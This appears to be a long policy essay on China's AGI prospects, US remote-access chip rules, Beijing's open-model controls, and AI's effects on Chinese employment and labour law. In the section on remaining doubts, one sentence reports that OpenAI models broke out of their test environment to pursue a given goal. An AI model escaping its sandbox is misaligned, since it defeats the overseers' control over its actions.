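How soon China needs Cai Fang's universal welfare state depends on how soon AGI arrives. By December 2026, AI systems built on language models had done several things that Chinese sceptics had thought were beyond them. Nobody had shown that these systems could gradually learn a job as an employee does, or match people at manual work. China's best models were some months behind America's, and its laboratories were short of chips. The government backed AI strongly, but little of what it did looked like a rush to build AGI.

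### The doubts that have failed

Zhu Songchun compares language models to a parrot that repeats what it has heard. Mathematics is the best evidence against this view. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, so there was no existing proof for a model to repeat. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An outside committee of five experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work behind it hadn't received proper credit.

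That complaint still supports part of the sceptics' case. Yang Yanqing and An Xu wanted to see whether a system could work out the axioms of a science from raw observations, without any scientific literature. A model that builds on human papers hasn't done that, though human mathematicians also build on other people's papers.

Chinese systems can also do difficult mathematics. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced that their AI got full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV.

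Zhu's other main objection is that language models don't understand causes. Long software tasks are quite a good test of this, at least for causes inside a computer. When a program fails after hours of work, an agent sees only the symptom and has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long such tasks can get before a model fails more than half the time. This "time horizon" is measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

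Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employer. A month-long project might consist of six 27-hour tasks, each depending on the one before. If the chances are independent and nobody corrects any mistakes, the model will finish the whole project once in 64 attempts on average. A person who checks the work after each task could greatly improve these odds. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Many office tasks don't have such answers, such as deciding which of two angry customers to help first.

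AI research includes both tasks that are easy to score and tasks that are harder to score. METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, and that they are improving on the harder-to-score work. Chow reports that in June, Anthropic said its Mythos model had brought it closer to recursive self-improvement. The company also wanted the world to be able to pause AI development, which some critics dismissed as marketing. Zhipu's agents, which tripled the output of a cluster of Chinese chips, are a smaller example with more published detail.

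Even if Zhu is right that AGI needs a different architecture, language models may help researchers find it. They can already write the code and run the experiments, so calling them a dead end is misleading.

Sceptics can fairly reply that the systems behind these results also learn from feedback, much as scientists such as Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun said AI should. But few of the founders proposed relying on prediction alone. The two camps now disagree more about how much to add to language models than about whether to add anything.

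### The doubts that remain

The sceptics have been right so far about robots' physical skill. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of four experts whose notes Asia Society published, thought foreigners underestimated China's advantage in robot hardware, but he found that the real limit was software, especially for handling objects. Unitree, the leading exporter, still did about 80% of its assembly work by hand. Graylin noted that this was adequate at its current production volumes. Still, a robot factory would be an obvious place to use dexterous robots if they existed.

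Liang Wenfeng's doubt about continual learning also stands. An agent that works for the equivalent of 27 hours on one task may not be able to spend six months in an office and get better at the job. The mathematical results aren't evidence on this question either.

Zhu's requirement that AGI set its own goals is harder to assess. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July found their own way to reach a goal that people had given them, so by Zhu's definition they were still far from AGI. That distinction wouldn't matter to an employer who wants to replace an accountant, because employers usually prefer to set the goals themselves.

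AGI means matching people across most intellectual tasks, so a machine could reach it without being able to fold a shirt. The sceptics' remaining points about robots are therefore better reasons to expect manual jobs to last than to expect AGI to be distant. AGI within a few years now looks plausible, but the trend in software tasks isn't enough to predict a date, because nobody knows how long continual learning will take to develop or whether the same methods will work on tasks without checkable answers.

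Earlier predictions give some idea of how much to trust the optimists and the sceptics:

| Claim | When made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is more than ten years away (Robin Li) | May 2024 | Nobody can settle this before 2034 |
| AGI will arrive in two, five or ten years (Liang Wenfeng) | July 2024 | The two-year date has passed; the others are open |
| Large models are far from being real tools of production (Sun Weimin) | 2025 | Wrong for software, since AI was writing 80% of MiniMax's new code by February 2026 |
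| Agents will do one to two weeks of human work in 2026 (Li Guangmi) | January 2026 | Close, at up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate |
| 2026 will bring a new paradigm in AI research (Tang Jie) | January 2026 | Unclear; faster self-improvement isn't one of the examples Tang gave |
| "Self-evolution" will be the biggest trend within a year (Luo Fuli) | March 2026 | On course, given the work at Anthropic and Zhipu |

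Li's forecast is the easiest to check. If a working week is 40 hours and METR's trend continues, the best models will reach a time horizon of one week in late January 2027 and two weeks in May. The forecast would then be wrong by only a few months. Luo's prediction also looks good. She had told an audience of policymakers and investors that there was already an "implementable and actionable path" to self-evolving models.

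### How far behind is China?

The best Chinese models are probably a few months behind the best public American ones. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) quotes Chi Zhang, an Alibaba Cloud executive, who put the gap at only "100 days" in June. This is one estimate, from an executive whose company sells Chinese AI.

If METR's trend applied equally to both countries, a 100-day lag would be nearly one doubling of task length. When American models could do 27-hour tasks, Chinese models could do tasks of about 14 hours. That is a serious disadvantage for a company that wants to automate AI research, but it might not matter much to a hospital that wants help with its records. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, and in July OpenAI was already testing one that was stronger than anything it sold.

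Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, best illustrates how close China has come and why the gap is hard to interpret. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that K3 drew attention for approaching the performance of the leading American systems with comparatively little computing power. Moonshot also faced allegations that it had improperly extracted capabilities from American models through distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and used Nvidia chips covered by export controls. If the allegations are true, K3 is evidence that China can follow quickly, but weaker evidence of how well its laboratories would do without American models to learn from.

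Chips are a bigger problem than ideas for Chinese laboratories. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100", referring to an Nvidia chip from 2022. Chinese laboratories therefore still relied largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to train their best models, and used them through data centres abroad. They also lost engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips.

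Huawei's answer is to connect more chips, with up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD working like one computer. Graylin thinks this is an expensive but workable way to train models, and a much less effective way to reduce the cost of answering users. Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, so a Chinese laboratory can do some serious work without Nvidia. The full SuperPoD was not due until the last quarter of 2026, and according to projections presented in the US Congress, a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's H200 would arrive in 2028.

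The shortage also affects customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, as Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how a rule that took effect on 19 November changed this:

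1. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.
2. Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines the number of operations a chip can do each second with the number of bits in each operation.
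3. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked buildings.
4. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
5. Exporters also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

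An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer Blackwell chips. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest product, but Paul Triolo, another of Asia Society's experts, writes that Moonshot needs thousands of Blackwells for its main training runs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop companies from getting round existing controls by renting computers in third countries. The "super intelligence" in the title is only President Trump's term for AI.

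Moonshot was looking for computing power in several places before the rule arrived. It reportedly wanted to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). According to documents first reported by Bloomberg, it also signed a deal for 32 servers in China containing banned chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, which suggests that even a leading laboratory was looking for small amounts.

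The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access.

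A slower release schedule would leave Moonshot further behind even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If each model is 100 days behind when it is released and the frontier keeps moving, Moonshot is about 190 days behind on average with a new model every six months, and about 280 days behind with one every 12 months. Other Chinese companies could fill some of the gaps with their own releases, though many of them also rent chips abroad.

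The prediction depends on Moonshot losing all its overseas access, which may not happen. Companies can apply for licences, and the American government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Chinese laboratories have also become good at working around shortages. Graylin judged in July that the controls had hindered work at the frontier, but that further tightening would achieve less because the workarounds had become routine.

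Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, puts recursive self-improvement at the centre of the American debate over technology controls. If AI can do AI research, access to chips matters more, because a laboratory with fewer chips in effect has fewer researchers.

### Three signs of a race

American officials and executives often assume that China is racing them to AGI. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". In February 2026, Chan proposed checking this assumption against what Beijing does about chip imports, computing power and open models. None of the three suggested a race at the time, and only the policy on open models has changed much since.

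| Indicator | February 2026 | December 2026 | What would show a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Beijing balanced imports of Nvidia's H200 against support for Chinese chips | Laboratories still short of Nvidia chips, partly because of American limits | Beijing lets laboratories import every advanced chip they can get, whatever this costs Chinese chipmakers |
| Centralised computing power | A slow plan to connect scattered data centres | Laboratories still arranged their own supply, while the state helped to allocate advanced chip-making capacity | The state takes over company data centres or reserves the best chips for one AGI project |
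| Open models | Beijing promoted them | Releases continued, with draft export controls and registration | Beijing makes the leading laboratories keep their best models closed |

Chan argues that a government in a hurry would have let in as many H200s as possible. Beijing was more cautious because it also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In July the laboratories depended on overseas data centres, which suggests that imports still weren't meeting their needs. But Washington was limiting sales too, so the shortage doesn't show how many chips Beijing would have accepted.

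This indicator also detects a short race better than a long one. A government that expected AGI within two years should take any chip on offer. One that expected it in ten years, and badly wanted to reach it first, might protect its own chipmakers for fear that the Americans would cut off foreign supplies. The November rule shows that this fear is reasonable.

Chan cites Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, who described the planned national computing network as a long-term project to make better use of scattered resources. Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. Moonshot, one of China's strongest laboratories, later turned away subscribers, which probably would not have happened if the state were pooling chips for such laboratories.

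The state has more influence over who gets Chinese chips. Triolo expects the government to work with Huawei, the chip manufacturer SMIC and other firms to allocate advanced manufacturing capacity. He thinks the first users of Huawei's Atlas 950 computers will mostly be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecoms operators and state companies, which need computers for many ordinary purposes. If DeepSeek instead received most of the machines, with instructions to build AGI, that would look much more like a race.

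### A gate for open models

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people planning cyberattacks can download open models too. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his July speech in Shanghai, but his next point was that AI must be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That same month, laboratory leaders told Graylin that they were under no pressure to close their models and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not have known about the policy, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than the reports implied.

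On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes large exceptions. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. The controls wouldn't cover technology that companies had already published openly, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licence. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final.

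China's draft export controls are aimed partly at cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find security flaws. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available to download at the time.

Six days after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could already use both companies' models. The new approval let the companies transfer the technology itself, for example to servers in another country. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing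 is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

The registrations suggest that Beijing wants to see what leaves the country. A refusal to register a much stronger model would be more significant, but even that wouldn't prove that Beijing was racing to AGI, because officials might just fear that criminals would use the model.

Chinese laboratories still publish their models, but this is not strong evidence against a race to AGI. A country that is behind gives up less by publishing than the leader would, and it gains users and goodwill. Whether they publish will be more informative if a Chinese laboratory takes the lead, because publishing its best model would then give away an advantage over the Americans.

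### What companies want and what the state pays for

AI can be China's top technological priority without AGI being the goal. Matt Sheehan calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". He says Xi values it because it can improve a huge number of industries, which is also the reasoning behind the AI+ plan. In the heading that introduces Sheehan's view, Thompson ranks AI lower, as one of China's many important technology bets, along with cars and energy.

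Sheehan thinks that Americans fit every mathematical result or safety incident into a story about approaching AGI. China's leaders see the same evidence but have not settled on that conclusion, so they could change their minds. *Qiushi*'s November warning about an intelligence explosion shows that the idea has at least reached Party journals. Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders share that doubt, they have less reason to race even if they expect AGI soon.

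This is compatible with Martin Chorzempa's claim that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers believe, because that claim concerns companies rather than leaders. Liang's leaked plan and Zhipu's work on self-improvement strengthened the evidence for it during 2026. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

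When the companies pursue AGI by the physical route Qian describes, their intentions are easy to miss, because a government grant for robots can support either an ordinary factory or a plan for AGI.

The state funds some AGI research under that name. Besides Zhu's institute in Beijing, Chan lists the Chongqing Institute for General AI and a new AGI research centre at the University of Science and Technology of China. But 通用人工智能 in an institute's name may mean only general-purpose AI, and local officials have other reasons to support such institutes. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A new AI institute could help with several of these even if it never produced AGI.

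State money also reaches companies that do want to build AGI. DeepSeek is partly state-owned, and Graylin thinks its valuation partly reflects an expectation of long-term state support. Central and local governments are seeking shares in other start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. An official might buy a stake to create jobs or build a national champion, while the founder spends the money on AGI. Beijing could therefore help fund AGI without having decided to race for it.

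China could have a secret state AGI programme. Chan doubts it, mainly because of the three indicators, and adds that Beijing would probably have stopped founders from talking about AGI so openly if it were running one. The founders' openness is weak evidence at best, since private companies' enthusiasm would be good cover for a government project. Chips are better evidence, because a large secret programme would need many thousands of them, and China's best-known laboratories can't get enough. The shortage makes such a programme more expensive, though a secret programme could also be causing the shortage.

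The American rule may make Beijing's behaviour harder to interpret. If Chinese laboratories lose access to the chips they rent abroad, officials will come under pressure to allocate the best domestic ones. They might give a few strong laboratories priority only because chips are scarce, but to Washington this would look much like the start of a state AGI project.

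## What has happened to jobs, and what the state has done

By late 2026, Chinese employers were hiring far fewer people in fields such as editing and customer service, and AI was probably part of the reason. AI had no clear effect on the national unemployment rate, but the government was worried enough to publish an 18-point plan in October 2026 that asks officials and companies to slow the replacement of workers.

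### How concern grew

Matt Sheehan has twice asked about a dozen influential Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks for the coming decade by how much each worried them. In early 2024 they ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth. In early 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far above the rest. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific", and in a group this small, a few different participants could change the order. But he sees the same shift across Chinese policy documents and state media.

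Sheehan's best explanation for the earlier calm is that China's leaders, who are about 60 on average, had spent their lives watching the economy destroy jobs and create better ones. GDP per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020.

A dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan helped to shake this confidence. In 2024 Baidu was introducing a driverless taxi service there called 萝卜快跑 ("Radish Run", or Apollo Go in English). In late June a local taxi company published a letter about its shrinking profits and its drivers' falling incomes. The letter was more about ride-hailing apps than robotaxis, but readers seized on its charge that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, meaning their livelihoods. A couple of weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian wasn't seriously hurt, but the argument over drivers' livelihoods became a top topic on Chinese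 social media.

All of that is on the public record. Sheehan also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike, paralysing the service by repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. He searched for written traces of this and found none. Censors may have removed them all, though he thinks such thorough removal would be unusual, or the story may be false. Several policy specialists independently told him that the Wuhan dispute had changed official thinking, which is decent evidence that the dispute mattered but doesn't show that the strike happened.

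State media changed their tone too. According to ChinaTalk, Xinhua once compared opponents of self-driving cars to people who smashed knitting machines. State outlets later began to treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government, but also as a danger in itself. In early 2026 *Science and Technology Daily* ran an article arguing that anxiety about technology must be "controllable", just as AI must be.

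### Why people who fear for their jobs still like AI

In September 2025 the Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users. Nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger people reported more anxiety about work. *People's Daily* reported the same year that 71.59% of its respondents worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". This was young people's second-biggest concern, after the cost of housing and living.

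Both figures probably exaggerate the fear of AI. An online survey misses many farmers and older workers. The *People's Daily* wording combines two worries, so a graduate who couldn't find a good job because of the property slump would also have agreed with it.

Other polls, several of them collected in an Asterisk essay, suggest the Chinese public is enthusiastic about AI. More than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. In another survey, 88% of Chinese and 48% of American respondents said they intentionally used AI. The essay also cites a finding that 95% were willing to accept AI, though 49% believed it would replace jobs.

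The essay attributes the combination to the mass layoffs at state companies in the late 1990s. Officials presented the reforms as inevitable, and many people blamed those who lost their jobs for failing to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they expect nobody to help them if they miss it. People rushed first to learn English, then to learn coding, and in 2023 more than 250,000 paid for basic AI courses.

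This is a plausible account of why someone would embrace a technology they fear, although the youngest workers, who are the most anxious, don't remember the 1990s. Many people may use AI simply because it helps them with their work today, while losing their job to it is only a possibility. The polls can't distinguish these motives because they don't include a question about whether people use AI out of enthusiasm or because they feel they have no choice.

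Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, told Chan and Fu (*Workers in China worry over being replaced*, 2026) that people who fear losing their jobs, or have already left them, are often eager to start their own AI businesses.

### What the unemployment figures show

Unemployment in China is concentrated among the young. The August figures below come from Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026), and the October figures come from 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

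| Age group (cities only) | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24, excluding students | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 25 to 29, excluding students | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 30 to 59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Everyone in the survey | 5.3% | 5.1% |

Youth unemployment was 18.9% in August, matching the highest rate since the statistics bureau adopted its current method. But it peaks every August, when new graduates start looking for work, so the best comparison is with the previous August, when it was also 18.9%, according to Stephen G. The overall rate hasn't changed either, averaging 5.2% over the first ten months of the year, the same as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

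The research firm IDC found that the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. If AI were already destroying jobs on a national scale, unemployment should have started to rise, unless something else was offsetting the losses.

Youth unemployment was also high before AI could have had much effect. In mid-2023 it reached 21.3%, nearly double the pre-pandemic rate, under an older method that included students. ChatGPT was then about seven months old and not officially available in China.

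The official unemployment rate misses some kinds of harm. It leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and graduates who take another degree because they can't find a job. A designer who loses a salaried job and starts delivering meals still counts as employed.

### Jobs that AI can do

Recruitment data show much bigger changes. Global Neighbours' *How AI is rewiring white collar work in China* cites figures from Zhaopin, a large recruitment site, for the first quarter of 2026. Demand for editors fell 29% from a year earlier, while demand for customer-service staff fell 23% and for visual designers 21%. Demand for people with language-model skills rose 73%.

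Companies might have hired fewer editors even without AI, because revenue was falling and the economy was weak. One way to separate the causes is to compare occupations. Suppose adverts for jobs AI can do fall from 100 to 70, while adverts for other jobs fall from 100 to 85. If the weak economy affected both groups equally, it accounts for 15 of the 30 lost adverts and AI for the other 15.

Researchers at Peking University and Zhaopin scored occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Li (2025) reports that editing and translation scored 0.89 in 2024, while human resources, administration, finance and law scored 0.68. Job adverts fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations with higher scores.

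The economy clearly mattered too. PwC's *AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divides Chinese occupations into four groups by their exposure to AI and finds that growth in job adverts has slowed in all four since 2022. Adverts for the less exposed jobs have grown faster since 2018, but ChatGPT came out four years after that, so language models may not explain the whole gap.

Several Chinese economists treat ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a natural experiment. A comparison of adverts from 2022 and 2023 suggests that hiring fell more in routine occupations than in others, and more for posts requiring no experience. But researchers who examined more than 550,000 adverts by listed companies up to March 2024 found no significant short-term effect on total hiring. The companies did ask for more education and experience, which makes it harder to get a first job even if the number of vacancies stays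 the same.

Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan studied more than 5 million adverts for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023. They estimate that ChatGPT cut daily pay by about 19.9% in exposed jobs such as translation, writing and programming. The end of Covid restrictions could explain part of the estimated effect. China abandoned most of them in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT appeared, and demand for waiters and shop assistants presumably recovered more than demand for people who worked online.

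Workers describe larger losses. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in the industry was less than half what it had been years earlier. This is one person's estimate, but it fits translators' very high exposure score. Du has found extra work training an AI model to translate, though that work may not last.

Learning to use AI didn't save Xia Xue's job either. Xia's company switched from filming short dramas to generating them with AI. Xia had already moved into AI video editing when the company dismissed its entire Beijing operations team. According to Global Neighbours, the new tools needed so little technical skill that the company could hire cheaper, less experienced people. The state's main remedy for displaced workers is training, which helps less when the new skill is easy to learn.

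Research on the years before chatbots is more encouraging. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, matched 1.6 million AI job adverts with a national household survey. Wages were about 0.2% to 0.3% higher for every 1,000 extra AI adverts in a city. Women's wages were 0.5% to 0.7% higher, while men's showed no measurable difference. The researchers controlled for many differences between cities, but a city with a growing technology industry may pay better for reasons other than AI. Their wage data stop in 2022, so they can't be used to measure how language models affected translators.

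Researchers at ShanghaiTech University think the damage to jobs so far is limited. They found that jobs asking for one to three years' experience are under pressure, according to Yicai Global's *AI restructures China's labor market but job disappearance is false proposition*. They expect no general unemployment crisis in the long run, but that forecast depends on what AI can do by then.

### How much Chinese work is physical?

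Most of these losses are in desk jobs. ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of Chinese work is physical, compared with 47% in the United States, which looks reassuring. The Chinese figure starts from a research centre's count of more than 400 million blue-collar workers outside farming, or 53% of the workforce. Farming employs another 22%, bringing the total to about 75%, the top of ChinaTalk's range of 70% to 75%.

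For the United States, ChinaTalk adds service occupations (16%), construction and natural resources (9%), and production and transport (12%), then includes shop-floor retail staff to reach 45% to 50%. It calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The two totals come from different kinds of data, which makes them harder to compare. The American categories also leave out most nurses and schoolteachers, who usually have to work in person, so including them would raise the American figure.

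Physical jobs aren't always safe either, as Wuhan's taxi drivers found. Even if no machine replaces them, physical workers can earn less because laid-off office workers may start driving or delivering food. The estimate is a reasonable guide to which workers language models will affect first, but not to how many they will eventually affect.

It also gives little indication of which job losses will cause the most anger. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese households spend 17.1% of their income on education, the highest share in the world. Many of them hope it will lead to an office job.

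### From one sentence to a national plan

The State Council published its AI+ plan on 26 August 2025. In one sentence of the plan, it told officials to strengthen "employment risk assessments" of AI applications and to steer innovation towards areas that could create jobs. Sheehan assumed nothing would come of this instruction. A couple of months later, a standards group finalised a national standard with guidance on assessing how generative AI affects jobs. The guidance was general and voluntary, but Chinese regulators often start this way. Their rules on labelling AI-generated content took four years to go from a vague requirement to a detailed one.

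In September 2025, China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 said that capital, technology and data were becoming more important while "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished", and predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. The previous year's version had described AI more mildly as "transforming traditional views on employment". The new wording is close to Kou Zonglai's argument that AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, though the framework is not a plan for redistributing that income.

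On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry announced that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs (Li 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). In March the 15th Five-Year Plan included a sentence calling on officials to address the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment. A *People's Daily* commentary that month described the plan's education measures as a safety net for workers. Sheehan points out that none of these measures would give displaced workers any money.

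In June the State Council issued an "employment-first" plan for 2026 to 2030. According to Huang's *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, the plan also prioritises stabilising employment in labour-intensive industries. Lexis China's *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* lists nine tasks, including better early warning of job losses. In July the labour ministry and three other agencies called for faster work on a system to assess AI's effect on jobs. Another five-year plan that month set a target of helping 25 million unemployed city workers back into work by 2030.

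The document that the ministry had promised in January appeared on 23 October. In it, the State Council's General Office tells local governments and ministries to:

- introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers
- be cautious about how widely and quickly AI spreads in labour-intensive industries
- assess the risk to jobs when they review AI projects that could cause large losses in fields where market entry is regulated
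- encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them change jobs
- survey the effects of AI on employment and include AI in their contingency plans for mass unemployment.

*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes this as a shift from responding to layoffs to limiting them in advance. But the buffer period is voluntary and has no minimum length. The General Office set no budget for retraining and no penalty for companies that ignore the advice.

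The risk assessments could be the government's most powerful tool, because officials can refuse to approve a project. They would work well in another dispute like the one in Wuhan, since robotaxis need permission to operate. They would do little for office jobs, where hiring has fallen most, because a bookkeeper's employer, for example, can subscribe to an AI agent without anyone's approval.

The General Office also wants eligible people to receive unemployment insurance promptly and in full. Workers normally have to contribute for at least a year before they can claim, so this doesn't help a graduate who never got a first job.

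### Two dismissals

Chinese arbitrators and judges have done more than the planners to protect workers, at least those who already have jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case of a technology company that had abolished an employee's post because AI could do the work. The Labour Contract Law requires employers to have a legal reason for dismissing someone, and the company claimed "a material change in the objective circumstances" on which the contract was based.

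A Xinhua commentary quoted by Sheehan says such a change must be unforeseeable and beyond the control of both employer and employee. A natural disaster or a change in government policy can qualify. The arbitrator decided that adopting AI didn't qualify, because the company had chosen to do it, and ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan. The Beijing authorities added that employers in this position should first consider changing the contract, retraining the worker or finding them another post.

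The second case came from Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek. A financial technology company told a quality inspector that AI could take over his work, and offered him a post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. He refused the 40% pay cut, and the company fired him. He won at arbitration and then in two courts, the second of which ruled in April 2026. The company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan.

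A company might still decide that dismissal is worth the cost. Chinese severance pay is normally one month's wages for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. Someone who earns 20,000 yuan a month and has worked for ten years would get 200,000 yuan after a lawful dismissal and 400,000 after an unlawful one. If AI saves the company the whole salary, the company recovers the extra 200,000 in ten months. The worker can ask for the job back instead, but this is less useful if the post no longer exists.

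Many workers never bring a case. Stephen G. reports that they find arbitration tedious and fear that a record of it will put off future employers. Most can't expect much help from a union either. The official federation nominally has about 300 million members, but ChinaTalk describes company unions as closer to human resources departments than to unions. The police have jailed people who tried to organise independently.

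Under both decisions, employers can still reduce staff by leaving posts empty when people resign or retire, letting short-term contracts expire, or using agency workers. They can also offer a transfer on better terms than the Hangzhou company did, though the case doesn't settle how large a pay cut would be acceptable. Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law also allows mass layoffs because of "major technological innovation", if the company first tries changing contracts, consults staff and reports its plan to the labour authorities. Taxi drivers who lose passengers to Baidu get no protection, because Baidu never employed them.

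Officials chose both decisions as "representative cases" (典型案例), which they publicise to show judges and employers what they want. The decisions don't bind other courts as an American precedent might. Publicising cases can spread a rule quickly, but it also makes the rule easy to abandon. If leaders later decided that Chinese companies needed to automate faster, they could publicise a case that an employer had won.

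### Prevention or delay?

Sheehan suspects that the authorities see the ban on such dismissals as a way to slow job losses and gain time. Staff turnover shows how this could work. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, 20% of whom leave each year, and AI reduces the number it needs to 40. If the company can't dismiss anyone but doesn't replace those who leave, it has 80 clerks after one year, 64 after two and 41 after four. Every clerk who wanted to stay has had at least four more years of work, but nearly all of the 60 surplus jobs have gone.

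The delay also shifts the burden to newcomers. The company used to hire 20 of them every year and now hires none. China's unemployment figures fit this pattern, with a steady 3.9% among people aged 30 to 59 and more than four times that among the young. The figures don't prove that the rulings caused this gap, which is older than both the rulings and chatbots. But the gap does mean that protecting existing employees doesn't help the people having the most trouble finding work.

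Officials have tried to make companies hire graduates. Some regions require recent graduates to make up at least half of new recruits at state companies. A Zhihu user quoted by Stephen G. describes an employer that takes on hundreds of graduates it doesn't need, most of whom have left or lost their jobs a year later. Similarly, research published in 2023 found that government subsidies raised employment when companies received them but had lost their effect a year later.

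Some of the October measures could prevent job losses. If AI is used first in jobs that nobody wants, it replaces no one, and taxi drivers keep their jobs while their city refuses to license robotaxis. But local officials have to help meet the AI+ plan's targets for the use of AI, which gives them a reason to approve most projects. Companies with many foreign competitors can't keep surplus staff for long, though Sheehan thinks China's dominance of manufacturing supply chains may make this easier for its exporters than it was 25 years ago.

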